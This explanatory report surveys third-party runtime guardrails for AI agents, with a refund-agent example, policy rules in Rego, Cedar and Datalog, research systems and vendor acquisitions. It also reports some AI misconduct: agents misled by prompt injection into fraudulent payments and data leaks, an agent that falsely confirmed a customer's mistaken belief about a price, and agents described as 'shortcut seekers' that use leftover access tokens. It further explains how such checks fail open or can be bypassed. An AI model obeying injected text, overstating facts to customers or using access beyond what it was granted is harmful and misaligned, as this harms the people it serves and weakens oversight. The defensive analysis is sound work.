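# Third-party runtime guardrails for AI agents: the market, the products and who is responsible when they fail

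## What an agent does, and where an outside check can be placed

A runtime guardrail for an AI agent is software outside the AI model that examines what the agent reads, writes or does while it is running, and allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person. A third-party guardrail comes from a company or open-source project other than the maker of the model. Businesses install guardrails because an agent with permissions over money, files or customer accounts can do serious damage when it goes wrong. People disagree about who should be responsible for that damage, and much of the disagreement depends on how the parts of an agent fit together and who controls each of them.

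### The loop and the four parts

An agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses software tools to carry out a task. A chatbot answers and stops. An agent, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. (Anthropic is the company that trains the Claude models.)

Suppose a retailer gives such an agent its customer-service inbox and lets it issue refunds. When a customer writes in, the model receives the message, the retailer's instructions and a list of available tools, and produces text proposing to look up the customer's order. That text has no effect until a surrounding program, the harness, reads it and turns it into a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. The tool runs, the harness adds the result to the model's input, and the model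 proposes the next step. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for software teams, this loop ends when the model replies without asking for a tool, produces a designated final output, or hits an error or a limit on turns.

Developers are already building agents like this one. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, a developer described a support agent meant to refund up to about $200 without manual approval and asked which safeguards others had found essential.

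Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness contains the instructions and limits the model works under, such as a rule that it must flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email, a calendar or, for the retailer, the payment system. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and internal systems it can reach. A weakness in one part can undo care taken in the others, so a well-trained model is still a risk if its refund tool is too permissive.

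Performance also depends on the combination of model and harness. Liu, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report from the United Nations University, cites a benchmark on which the same model, GPT-5.4, scored 48.4% inside Anthropic's Claude Code harness and 56.8% inside OpenAI's Codex. Liu also notes that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. A refund takes far fewer steps, but a busy retailer's agent handles so many refunds that it would still make some mistakes at that rate.

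### How agents reach tools, and how attackers reach agents

Before late 2024, every agent framework had its own way of describing tools, and tool authors had to write a separate adapter for each. Anthropic then introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard with a single format for describing tools. The program that runs the agent, which the standard calls the host, opens a separate connection to each outside service's MCP server. It requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, description and schema of permitted inputs. To use a tool, the host sends its name and the inputs. Anthropic later donated the standard to a fund under the Linux Foundation, and its announcement, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, reported more than 10,000 active public servers. MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were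 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

A shared format makes agents' actions easier to check, because one piece of software can read calls to many different services. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made this easier still by requiring calls sent over the web to carry their method and tool name in headers, so a gateway on the route can sort them without reading the message body. The standard does not require anyone to put a gateway there. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but only recommends, with a "should", that a human be able to refuse a call. Son (2026) points out in *Governed MCP* that the host has no duty to run any safety check before it invokes a tool.

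The attack that most worries security specialists is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox that tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix, advises designers to put fixed, non-AI limits on what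 the system can do, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" the attack.

Attacks on agents are no longer limited to demonstrations. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) summarises two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which text hidden on malicious websites led agents to make unauthorised payments. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that, three months earlier, researchers found they could use public web forms to extract company data from agents built on Microsoft's and Salesforce's platforms. Both companies issued patches.

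### Training, built-in controls and outside guardrails

A lab (the company that trains the model) can try to make the model itself cautious. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This training makes bad proposals rarer but doesn't rule them out.

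Whoever makes the harness can add controls that work regardless of what the model proposes. In Anthropic's own products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Liu treats such controls as a distinct layer of the harness that determines when a proposed action may be carried out. Liu argues that an agent needs both careful model training and harness controls, because a carefully trained model can still carry out harmful calls in a permissive harness, and a strict harness cannot make up for a weak model's poor work.

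A third-party runtime guardrail does much the same job as the built-in controls, but a different company writes and maintains it. It can attach to the harness through hooks, which are points before and after each tool call where the harness runs someone else's code. It can also sit between the harness and the tool, or screen the model's input and output. A check outside the model can still be within the agent's reach. Son shows that a safety library running in the same process as the agent gives weak protection, because code in that process can skip the library, overwrite it or change its verdict.

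### The four parties

The lab controls the model's training and often also sells the harness. If it hosts the model, it can watch the traffic for attacks, as Anthropic does. But the lab can't know the retailer's refund policy unless the retailer writes it into the instructions.

The tool vendor runs the service that the agent calls. For the retailer this might be Stripe, the payments company, which offers its own Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Stripe can refuse a call, demand confirmation or restrict what a given key can do, but by design it sees only part of what the agent is doing. Under MCP's architecture, the full conversation stays with the host, and servers should not be able to read it or see into one another. This protects customers' privacy, but it leaves each tool vendor poorly placed to spot a dangerous combination of tools, such as one that reads hostile text and another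 that sends money. A March 2026 post on the MCP blog describes this risk as a property of the session, not of any one server.

The guardrail vendor sees only what the deployer sends to its product. It can change whether an action is approved, but not the model that proposed the action or the tool that would carry it out.

The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use, here the retailer. It chooses the model, the tools and the permissions, and it holds the order and warehouse records. It can also weaken safeguards that others have built, sometimes with a few clicks. It cannot retrain the lab's model, and in most cases it cannot inspect it.

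One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains models and also publishes a kit for building agents that includes guardrails. Microsoft sells a platform for building agents, and one of its teams has drafted a specification for an outside checkpoint, *MCP Security Gateway* (2025). A retailer that writes its own refund rules supplies its own guardrails. Whether a firm is a "third party" therefore depends on the deployment, since the same firm may be the independent checker in one and the maker of the agent in another.

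### A $4,000 refund, step by step

A customer writes to tell the retailer that a $4,000 dining table arrived cracked, a courier has already collected it, and the refund is overdue. The retailer's policy is to refund only after the warehouse logs the return. The warehouse has logged nothing, so a refund now would break the policy. A check could be placed at any of seven points.

1. The message arrives. A content classifier, a model that scores text for signs of attack, can read it first. OpenAI's guide illustrates this with a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. A classifier has a fair chance of catching that. It has little to catch in a polite letter with a false story. Timing matters as well: OpenAI's kit by default runs such checks alongside the agent, so a retailer needs to make sure the verdict comes in before any money goes out.

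2. The agent looks up the order and the returns record. Each result is more text for the model, and some of it may come from outsiders. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has sketched a hypothetical case in which hidden text on a product page tells an agent to skip the return check and refund at once. A guardrail can scan what tools send back as well as what the agent sends out, and Microsoft's draft provides for both.

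3. The model proposes a refund, or declines to. Only training and instructions work at this point. A good model notices the empty returns record and asks about it.

4. The harness prepares the call. OpenAI advises developers to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk, by factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and to send large refunds to a person. A simple limit on the amount would stop this one. An outside rule attached through a hook could do the same.

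5. The call travels to Stripe. A gateway on the route can hold it. The guardrail vendor PolicyLayer publishes a rule for this purpose, PolicyLayer's *create_refund*, which refuses any call to a tool of that name until a human approves. Names turn out to be slippery, though. In Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documentation, refunds go through a general tool, `stripe_api_write`, which also handles many harmless updates. PolicyLayer's rule denies unlisted tools by default, so it would block the refund along with every other change. A retailer that then allowed `stripe_api_write`, to let its agent correct customers' details, would let refunds through too unless it added a rule that read the contents of each call. The tool name in the new MCP headers would not help.

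6. Stripe receives the call. If the agent is acting under an employee's login, Stripe requires that person to approve the refund in its dashboard, whatever approval settings the harness has. If the agent has its own key, a default rule sends the refund to a reviewer, and nobody can approve their own request. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, the account holder can change that default rule or delete it.

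7. The money moves and the agent writes back to the customer. A last check can read the reply. Words alone can do harm, as the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap found in July 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that the company suspended its agent after it wrongly confirmed a customer's belief that a subscription price would more than double. The real rise was from $66 to $69.50 for 48 rolls, but a typo in the company's email had given the new price for 24. There was no attacker, and a guardrail that looked only for forbidden payments would have had nothing to block.

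A limit on the amount would stop this refund because it is large, while PolicyLayer's rule and Stripe's approval steps apply to refunds of any size. This refund is wrong because of the empty line in the warehouse record, and a check can act on that only if the retailer gives it access to the record. A limit of $1,000 also delays every honest customer with a broken table, and it lets through twenty false claims of $200 each. Human approval has a similar weakness if the reviewer sees an amount and a name but not the returns record, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated approval requests.

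Suppose the $4,000 goes out anyway. The retailer can argue that a competent model would have read the returns record. The lab can answer that the retailer gave the agent a refund tool with no limit. Stripe can point to an approval rule that the retailer deleted, and the guardrail vendor can point to a tool that the retailer chose to allow. These statements could all be true, which leaves open who should have stopped the refund and who should pay for it.

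## The products on sale and how each checks an action

Products that check agents' actions fall into six rough types: content classifiers, policy engines, MCP proxies, hooks inside coding agents, sandboxes and supervising services. The types overlap because the first two are ways to judge an action, while the other four mostly describe where the check happens. A proxy or hook usually uses a policy engine or classifier to judge the action.

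On 23 November 2026, Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* (2026) listed 24 platforms, three of them open source or with an open-source edition. The category doesn't exactly match runtime guardrails. It includes Deckard, a read-only scanner that finds unapproved agents on a company's systems but can't block anything, and it leaves out Lakera Guard, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, agentgateway and Arcjet, all described below. The index checks its entries against vendors' sites and other public sources, but it marked its own lab results as pending for every product cited from it here.

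Few vendors publish prices. HOL Guard is free on one machine, with a paid add-on for teams. Obsidian has a free plan for up to 1,000 users, but it only finds unsanctioned AI and other software. The modules that contain runtime guardrails have no public list price. Arcjet charges by usage. Microsoft's toolkit and NVIDIA's OpenShell are open source, but the buyer still has to pay staff to write the rules and keep the software running.

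### Fixed rules and probabilities

A policy engine applies written rules and always gives the same answer for the same input. A content classifier estimates the probability that a text is an attack or contains private data, and someone has to set the threshold for raising an alarm.

Rules and classifiers fail in different ways. A rule fails when its author forgot a case or when it receives false facts, and it fails every time the same problem arises until somebody corrects it. A classifier gets some share of cases wrong, even among the kinds it was built for, and adjusting its threshold to miss fewer attacks causes more false alarms, and vice versa. But a classifier can respond to an attack that nobody described in advance, which a rule about refund amounts can't do.

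### Content classifiers

Lakera Guard, which the security company Check Point now sells as Check Point AI Guardrails, is a classifier that the deployer's software calls at each step of a conversation. Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* specifies that the software should send the conversation so far, with each message labelled by its source. The label determines how the service handles the message. The service treats the retailer's own instructions as trusted and does not screen them. It screens the customer's latest message as input, the model's latest reply as output, material returned by tools as untrusted content, and tool calls as the agent's actions.

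It screens only the most recent exchange and uses earlier messages as context. If a harness called it only once, on the customer's opening letter, the guardrail would not screen the later tool results or the refund call.

The detectors then produce their estimates. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI*, a guide to connecting the service to LiteLLM's model-routing software, shows an older response with a score of 0.999 for prompt injection and 0.0 for a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules). The current service condenses the scores into a single true-or-false field, "flagged", but a deployer can request a breakdown by detector with confidence levels. The retailer's code has to read the result and stop the message or call, because the service does not block anything itself. In Detect mode the field is always false, so a company can log what the classifier would have caught before letting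 it interrupt customers.

Check Point's *Policies* describes four sensitivity levels. L1 flags only detections with very high confidence. L4, which Check Point labels "Paranoid", is the default and flags anything that might be a threat. Check Point warns that its default policy will probably flag too much for production use. One common cause of false alarms is a harness that pastes the deploying company's instructions into the customer's message, because commands in that position look like prompt injection. Encoded images and long random strings also cause false alarms.

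Check Point, which sells the product, says customers typically have a false-positive rate below 0.5% at production scale, once its engineers have calibrated the detectors to their data. The chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation grows with the number of checks. If a refund conversation needed six screenings, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 3% of legitimate conversations would be flagged at least once.

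The delay depends on the length of the text and the number of detectors. It is harder to manage when replies appear word by word, because the classifier may judge an unfinished sentence. In Check Point's example, the classifier flags a harmless sentence about hobbies when it has read only "I like to kill", then passes it once the words "time by playing video games" arrive. A company can hold each piece back until the check finishes, or show it and withdraw it if the classifier flags it. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* describes a different approach, in a guardrail built on Meta's Llama Guard classifier. On one of Cloudflare's two interfaces, the guardrail evaluates a streamed reply and logs the result, but the customer still receives the whole reply.

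### Policy engines and a rule for refunds

A policy engine receives a structured description of a proposed action, including who is acting, which tool they want to use and the inputs. Rego is the rule language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that many companies already use to control access to ordinary software. Cedar is Amazon's rule language for access control.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit accepts rules in either language or in YAML, a plain format for settings. It sits between the agent's client and the tool servers, checks every tool call against the rules before it runs, and allows it, denies it or requires approval. It also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and inspects tool outputs. In Microsoft's own benchmarks, evaluating a typical set of rules adds less than a millisecond per call. As of April 2026 the toolkit was in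 public preview, so its features could still change.

Suppose the retailer decides that any refund over $500 needs a person's approval. In Rego, with amounts in cents, the rule could be:

```rego
package retailer.refunds
import rego.v1

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if {
    input.action == "issue_refund"
    input.amount_cents > 0
    input.amount_cents <= 50000
}

decision := "ask_a_person" if {
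    input.action == "issue_refund"
    input.amount_cents > 50000
}
```

Every line inside a pair of braces has to be true for that answer to apply. If neither block applies, the answer is "deny". The $4,000 request goes through like this:

1. The model proposes the refund. The harness turns the proposal into an input with the action `issue_refund` and the amount 400000.
2. The engine tries the "allow" block. The action matches and the amount is positive, but 400,000 is more than 50,000, so the block fails.
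3. The engine tries the "ask_a_person" block. Both lines are true, and the engine returns that answer.
4. The harness holds the call and puts it in a queue. Stripe has received nothing.
5. A member of staff opens the request and, if the queue includes the returns record, can see that the entry is missing.
6. If the reviewer approves, the harness releases the held call.

For step 6, Arcjet's *AI agent security* advises developers to resume from a stored record of the approval rather than a yes-or-no value passed along by the model, since an agent able to supply that value could approve its own refunds. Arcjet also recommends sending an idempotency key, a unique tag that stops a payment system from paying the same refund twice, and keeping the set of actions that need a person's approval small, since reviewers tire of a long queue.

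The engine can apply its rule correctly and still allow a refund that is over the limit. If a programmer sends the amount of a $4,000 refund in dollars instead of cents, the engine receives 4000, compares it with the limit of 50,000 cents and allows the refund as though it were for $40. The harness must also recognise a refund that arrives under Stripe's general tool name, `stripe_api_write`, and label it `issue_refund`. Otherwise the engine denies the refund, as it does any action it has no rule for.

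The rule also ignores the returns record. Adding `input.return_logged == true` to both blocks would fix that, provided that the harness looks up the warehouse record and includes the result in the input. The request for the dining table would then fail both blocks and get the default "deny", with no reviewer involved. More bands are also easy to add. *Policy Development*, the guide to a small open-source project called abi-core, has a rule for financial trades that requires approval for amounts of 5,000 or more and refuses those of 50,000 or more.

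Cedar works with permissions and prohibitions:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount_cents <= 50000 ||
  context.approved_by_person
};
```

Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`. It can only allow or deny, so it denies the $4,000 request the first time. The program around the engine then has to ask a person for approval, record it and submit the request again. Cedar's attraction is that its evaluation algorithm is formally verified, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) points out. The proof covers how the engine applies the rules it is given, but not whether those rules are right, such as whether a retailer should have set the limit at $500.

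### MCP proxies

An MCP proxy checks traffic between an agent and its tools. Agentgateway, an open-source proxy, added this function in version 1.3, and *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, by Posta, explains how it works. The agent's client sends its request to the gateway. The deployer has specified which kinds of request need a check, and whether to check the request, the tool's result or both. For those kinds, the gateway calls a separate policy server, which passes, rejects or alters the request. If the request passes, the gateway forwards it to the tool and can then send the result for a second check before the agent receives it.

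A policy server can alter a database result by removing customers' personal details, so the agent can carry on with the rest. Posta lists five possible verdicts when Microsoft's toolkit is the policy server: allow, deny, warn, escalate to a person, and transform. The gateway passes on each call's contents as well as the tool's name, so a policy rule can check the refund amount in a `stripe_api_write` call.

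Every check adds a round trip to the policy server. If that server is down or returns an invalid response, agentgateway rejects the call by default, but the deployer can set it to let calls through. The default seems right for a refund agent, though no customer gets a refund while the policy server is broken.

Obsidian Security launched a commercial equivalent, the MCP Security Proxy, on 10 November 2026. According to the Agent Security Index, it identifies the user behind each call, checks the call against the company's policies, and then allows it, blocks it or, where the connected application supports it, requires approval. It also keeps the application's access token out of the AI client, so the agent can't use it to bypass the proxy and call the application directly.

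A proxy can also call a classifier, but this adds the classifier's delays and false alarms. Apache APISIX's *ai lakera guard* documents a plug-in through which APISIX, an open-source gateway, sends text to Lakera and can then block it or raise an alert. By default, the plug-in scans only prompts sent to the model, so replies go unchecked unless the company changes the setting.

### Hooks inside coding agents, and sandboxes

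Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex run commands directly on a programmer's computer. Many of those commands never pass through an MCP proxy, so vendors attach their checks to the agent itself.

HOL Guard is an open-source guardrail that runs on the developer's own machine. When the agent is about to run a risky shell command, read a stored password, change its MCP settings or install a package, HOL Guard pauses the action and asks the developer to approve or block it. The main drawback is that these requests take up the developer's attention. Its makers say it is neither a network firewall nor a complete defence against prompt injection, which is more modest than most marketing in this field.

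CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian is built for large companies. It hooks into five coding agents, monitors activity on employees' computers through CrowdStrike's existing sensor, and inspects network traffic from those computers. It can enforce policy on the agents it hooks into and also find agents that nobody registered. On 3 November 2026 CrowdStrike added a kill switch that cuts off access to chosen AI models at a gateway. The retailer's refund agent would probably run on a cloud server, but the index lists coverage for Linux, cloud workloads and Kubernetes (software for running programs across many servers) as pre-beta.

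A sandbox restricts what an agent's process can reach, whatever commands it issues. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in a separate sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel. A YAML file lists the files, system calls and network destinations that the agent may use. OpenShell checks each attempted action against this list, allows or denies it, and logs the decision. The agent never handles real passwords or keys. OpenShell is young software, and until version 0.1.6, released in late October 2026, its gateways could start without authentication.

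Rules about files and destinations work well for stopping an agent from sending customer records to an unknown server, but poorly for controlling refunds, since refunds of $40 and $4,000 go to the same address at Stripe. Companies can add a product that reads the traffic. Noma Security announced in October 2026 that its runtime product works with OpenShell to inspect prompts and tool calls, and to block, redirect or mask them.

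### Supervising services

Some vendors sell a service that monitors a company's agent as it works and checks its actions against the company's rules. Pretxt launched one on 17 November 2026. *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the service watches for agents that skip required steps or invent exceptions to policy, and tries to correct them without stopping their work. Many monitoring tools use a second language model to judge an agent's actions. Pretxt's founders rejected that approach as slow, expensive and too reliant on guesswork, and built what Wheatley calls a "near-deterministic" engine that evaluates actions in milliseconds. The company estimates that it is up to 60 times faster than tools that use a model as judge. That figure doesn't measure how often the engine is wrong, and "near-deterministic" doesn't specify whether the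 same action will always get the same verdict.

Arcjet's *Agent guards* describes its mechanism in much more detail. A developer adds a call to Arcjet's software immediately before the action. The call carries a label such as `refund.issued`, the identity of the user or service responsible, and whatever values the rule needs. Arcjet finds the policy for that label, evaluates it and returns ALLOW or DENY. The policies use a restricted form of Rego with no network access, clock or randomness, so the same inputs always give the same answer. A new rule starts in dry run, where Arcjet only records what it would have denied.

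Developers put the call in the application's code and supply the values, while a security team owns the rule and can change it without a new release. Riley (2026), in *Arcjet launches runtime security to track and control AI agents in production*, gives a cap on refunds as an example. Arcjet's *Policy contract* warns that a call can return ALLOW if no published policy matches its label, so one misspelled label could leave every refund unchecked. Arcjet tells developers to wait for both the ALLOW and confirmation that a policy was applied.

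Arcjet's rules can also use a classifier's output. In one of its examples, a rule denies a destructive tool call only if Arcjet's detector has found prompt injection in the message that triggered the call. The rule itself is fixed, but it depends on a detector that can be wrong. This is a sensible way to use a classifier, because a false alarm blocks only destructive tool calls, not ordinary replies.

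A check that runs out of time can block a legitimate action. Arcjet says its server can take up to three seconds to screen text longer than about 2 KB for sensitive information, but its client software stops waiting after two seconds by default. According to Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference*, recent releases deny the action if a required check doesn't finish. Older releases could report an unfinished check as ALLOW, with a separate warning that the developer's code had to look for. If a customer's honest complaint is long enough to delay the check, a recent release could therefore block the refund, while an older one could allow it without a completed check.

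### Rules that need a memory

The $500 rule can't stop a string of small false claims, and neither can any other limit on single refunds, because the engine evaluates each request separately. In Posta's security example, the rules may permit each step as an agent reads a configuration file, queries a database for passwords and then contacts an outside server.

For refunds, the retailer can add a running total per customer:

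```rego
total := input.refunded_30_days_cents + input.amount_cents

decision := "allow" if {
    input.action == "issue_refund"
    input.amount_cents > 0
    total <= 50000
}

decision := "ask_a_person" if {
    input.action == "issue_refund"
    input.amount_cents > 0
    total > 50000
}
```

A customer's first two $200 claims go through, bringing the total to $400. A third would bring it to $600, so it goes to a person. The $4,000 request goes to a person whatever the customer's history.

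The rule itself keeps no history, so a separate program has to record each refund, add up the customer's last 30 days and supply the total. If that program omits refunds that staff issue by hand in Stripe's dashboard, the total is too low. If two $400 requests arrive together, both may be checked against a total of zero and go through, unless the program reserves the money before it answers. Each total also covers only one account, so the rule won't catch a fraudster who spreads refunds across twenty accounts.

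Two research systems from 2026 build the agent's history into the rule system. One is FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues, which records each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph and links each event to any later event it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE gathers the events that led to it and evaluates rules written in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. If any rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it and gives the agent the reason.

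One of their examples, for a coding agent, adds up the lines of code that no security scan has covered and blocks further edits once the sum passes 1,000. The same pattern works for money. In simplified notation, where `:-` means "if", the retailer's rules might be:

```
Deny(a) :- RefundRequest(a, order, customer, amount),
           not ReturnLogged(order).

RefundedSoFar(customer, total) :-
           Customer(customer),
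           total = sum x : { RefundPaid(_, customer, x) }.

Deny(a) :- RefundRequest(a, order, customer, amount),
           RefundedSoFar(customer, total),
           total + amount > 50000,
           not Approved(order, amount).
```

Datalog treats anything it can't derive from the recorded facts as false. The agent's search of the returns record found no entry for the dining table, so `ReturnLogged` is false and FORGE denies the refund, whatever the amount. The agent's lookup is already in the graph, so the retailer doesn't have to build a second one. FORGE builds its graph from a session's events, so to cover refunds from last month's conversations, the retailer would have to connect the rule to its payment records through an outside function, which FORGE allows.

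Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated customer service, with rules translated from an airline's and a retailer's written policies. One retail rule required the agent to read an order's details before changing it, and another allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Across three models, task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer, apparently because a blocked agent could read the reason and correct itself. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE than without it. The median decision took less than a millisecond, and average running time rose by less than 7%.

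Fixed rules don't rely on probabilities, but they can still block a lot of legitimate work, and stricter rules block more. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in tool results, FORGE's rules cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%. They also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without an attack from 83.7% to 62.5%.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that run commands on a computer, where the text of a command may not reveal what it does. Tether stores its memory in labels attached to files and other resources. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds any outgoing network request, and records the program's calls to the operating system. It uses this information to work out which of eleven basic actions, such as read, copy and upload, the command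 performed. It then applies the rules and either makes the changes permanent or discards them.

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but the report takes on the inventory's "Sensitive" label. When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether denies it, because its rule allows an upload only if the file's label is "Public". The rule works however many intermediate copies the agent makes, because the label follows the data. Tether's labels can't be used for arithmetic, so the retailer could use Tether to keep customer records from leaking, but not to enforce a limit on a running total.

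On test runs in which Tether could trace every action, it blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Some of those false alarms occurred because a broad text search happened to open a secret file, and Tether then treated the agent as having read it. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each action. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks, with 9.7% false alarms. When the researchers gave it Tether's rules as text, its false alarms fell to 3.5%, below Tether's rate, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks. The comparison somewhat favors Tether, because the researchers refined its rules by trying them on runs from the benchmarks. The tracing tool also slowed their experiments considerably, and they propose replacing it with a faster one.

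Products on sale are also moving towards checking series of actions. Microsoft wrote in April 2026 that its toolkit did not yet connect a series of individually permitted calls, and put this on its roadmap. Posta, however, describes a record of earlier calls as one of the toolkit's additions to a plain policy engine. Arcjet says it is moving from single checks to policies that cover a whole workflow. On 28 October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry, an open-source rule language for detecting multi-step attacks in the records of what agents did. Cisco says Quarry already runs inside its commercial product, AI Defense.

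## The case for a control independent of the model's maker

Most companies that sell runtime guardrails argue that the check on an agent should come from someone other than the lab that trained its model. They profit if buyers agree, but buyers can test most of these arguments themselves.

### Reasons for an outside check

Suppose the letter about the cracked dining table leads the retailer's agent to conclude that a refund is due. Asking the same model whether the refund is permitted won't help much, because it will have the same letter as input and will probably give the same answer. The letter can't affect a rule that uses only the amount and the warehouse record. Accountants separate duties for a similar reason, so the clerk who requests a payment can't also approve it.

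Orchid Security, which sells software for managing the accounts and permissions of people and machines, makes a version of this argument in an article for The Hacker News (2026). It calls agents "shortcut seekers" and warns that an agent looking for the quickest way to finish a task may use a forgotten account or a leftover access token, even if it shouldn't have that access. Orchid wants companies to give agents only temporary, minimal permissions and to make a named person accountable for each agent. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells runtime protection, argues that good design alone can't make AI trustworthy and that companies have to keep testing it while it runs.

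Agents in Palumbo and colleagues' retail simulation completed most of their tasks with no guardrail. The research firm Gartner, quoted by another vendor, Holistic AI, is therefore too sweeping when it says that agents "simply can't be trusted to follow instructions as intended". But a retailer still has to plan for the failures, and it can't know in advance which requests will go wrong.

A second argument is that a company using models from several labs could write its rules once in an outside control and keep them when it changes models. A retailer, for example, might have one lab's model answering customers, another's writing code and a third's reconciling accounts, each with its own permission settings. SentinelOne promises in *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* that Prompt Security, a guardrail vendor it bought in 2025, will apply the same safeguards to models from OpenAI, Anthropic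 and Google, and to models that a company runs itself. Orchid adds that once an agent calls outside tools or delegates work to agents elsewhere, no single platform can supervise the whole job.

A retailer can't easily write its rules once and use them with every agent. Orchid reports Gartner's view that connecting guardrails to different agent platforms remains difficult because standard interfaces are missing. Someone also has to match each new agent's tool names and inputs to the rules.

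The deployer also knows its policies better than the lab does, and it is the first to learn when one needs to change. If a supplier ships a bad batch of tables, the retailer may want to raise the refund limit for that product on Monday and lower it again on Friday. Editing a policy file takes minutes, while a lab may take months to train a new model.

David DeSanto, chief executive of the software-package supplier Anaconda, and Sahil Agarwal of the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI argue that companies should be able to "define their own guardrails" instead of inheriting a supplier's defaults. Holistic AI quotes a Gartner forecast that, through 2028, at least 80% of unauthorised agent transactions will come from breaches of a company's own policies, such as sharing too much information, and not from malicious attacks. If that is right, most unauthorised transactions will break rules that the deployer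 is best placed to write. However, a manager who can raise a limit in minutes may forget to lower it again.

The last argument for an independent control is that its seller has no model to promote, so it has less reason than a lab to excuse a model's failures. A lab makes money when customers give its agents more work, and a control that blocks a task can make the agent look worse. After an accident, the lab also has a reason to blame the customer's settings.

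DeSanto and Agarwal describe an Anaconda customer whose engineers did a year's work in under two months by standardising on one lab's products. When asked, neither the engineers nor their managers could confidently say that the result was secure, because the models were a black box to them. DeSanto and Agarwal also report that Enkrypt tested models from Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and found exploitable weaknesses in all of them, which a lab would be less eager to publish about its own model.

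However, a guardrail vendor has its own reason to make the danger look large. In announcing its purchase of Enkrypt, Anaconda (2026) reported that Enkrypt had scanned 25,000 MCP servers in two months and found more than 143,000 vulnerabilities, affecting 73% of the servers. The announcement doesn't break these down by severity, so a buyer can't tell how many would let an attacker do harm. Because Enkrypt is independent of the labs, its claims about their models are more credible than its claims about the need for its own product.

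Of these arguments, only the one about incentives requires the control's owner to have no model to promote, so its strength depends on who owns the guardrail vendors. The others don't require a separate company. The retailer could use fixed approval settings in the lab's harness to stop the model from judging its own permissions, and it could set its own limits there too. A lab could also sell a single set of controls for its rivals' agents, if customers trusted it to.

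### Who owns the guardrail vendors

Larger companies bought at least six guardrail vendors between June 2025 and August 2026. The prices below come from the buyers' own statements: a securities filing by SentinelOne (*Form 8-K*, 2025), an earnings report by Check Point (2026), and press releases from Snyk (2025), F5, Proofpoint (2026) and Anaconda. The announcement date for Lakera comes from Check Point's September 2025 release, which Quiver Quantitative (2025) reprinted.

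| Buyer and its main business | Guardrail vendor | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk: finding security flaws in software | Invariant Labs | Announced 24 June 2025 | Not disclosed |
| SentinelOne: detecting attacks on computers and networks | Prompt Security | Agreed 5 August 2025; completed 5 September 2025 | About $180 million in cash and shares |
| F5: delivering and securing applications | CalypsoAI | Announced 11 September 2025 | $180 million, mainly in cash |
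| Check Point: network security | Lakera | Announced 16 September 2025; completed in the fourth quarter | About $190 million net cash |
| Proofpoint: email and data security | Acuvity | Announced 12 February 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Anaconda: software packages and tools for AI developers | Enkrypt AI | Announced 4 August 2026 | Not disclosed |

F5 has since completed its purchase, according to Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI*. The three disclosed prices total about $550 million.

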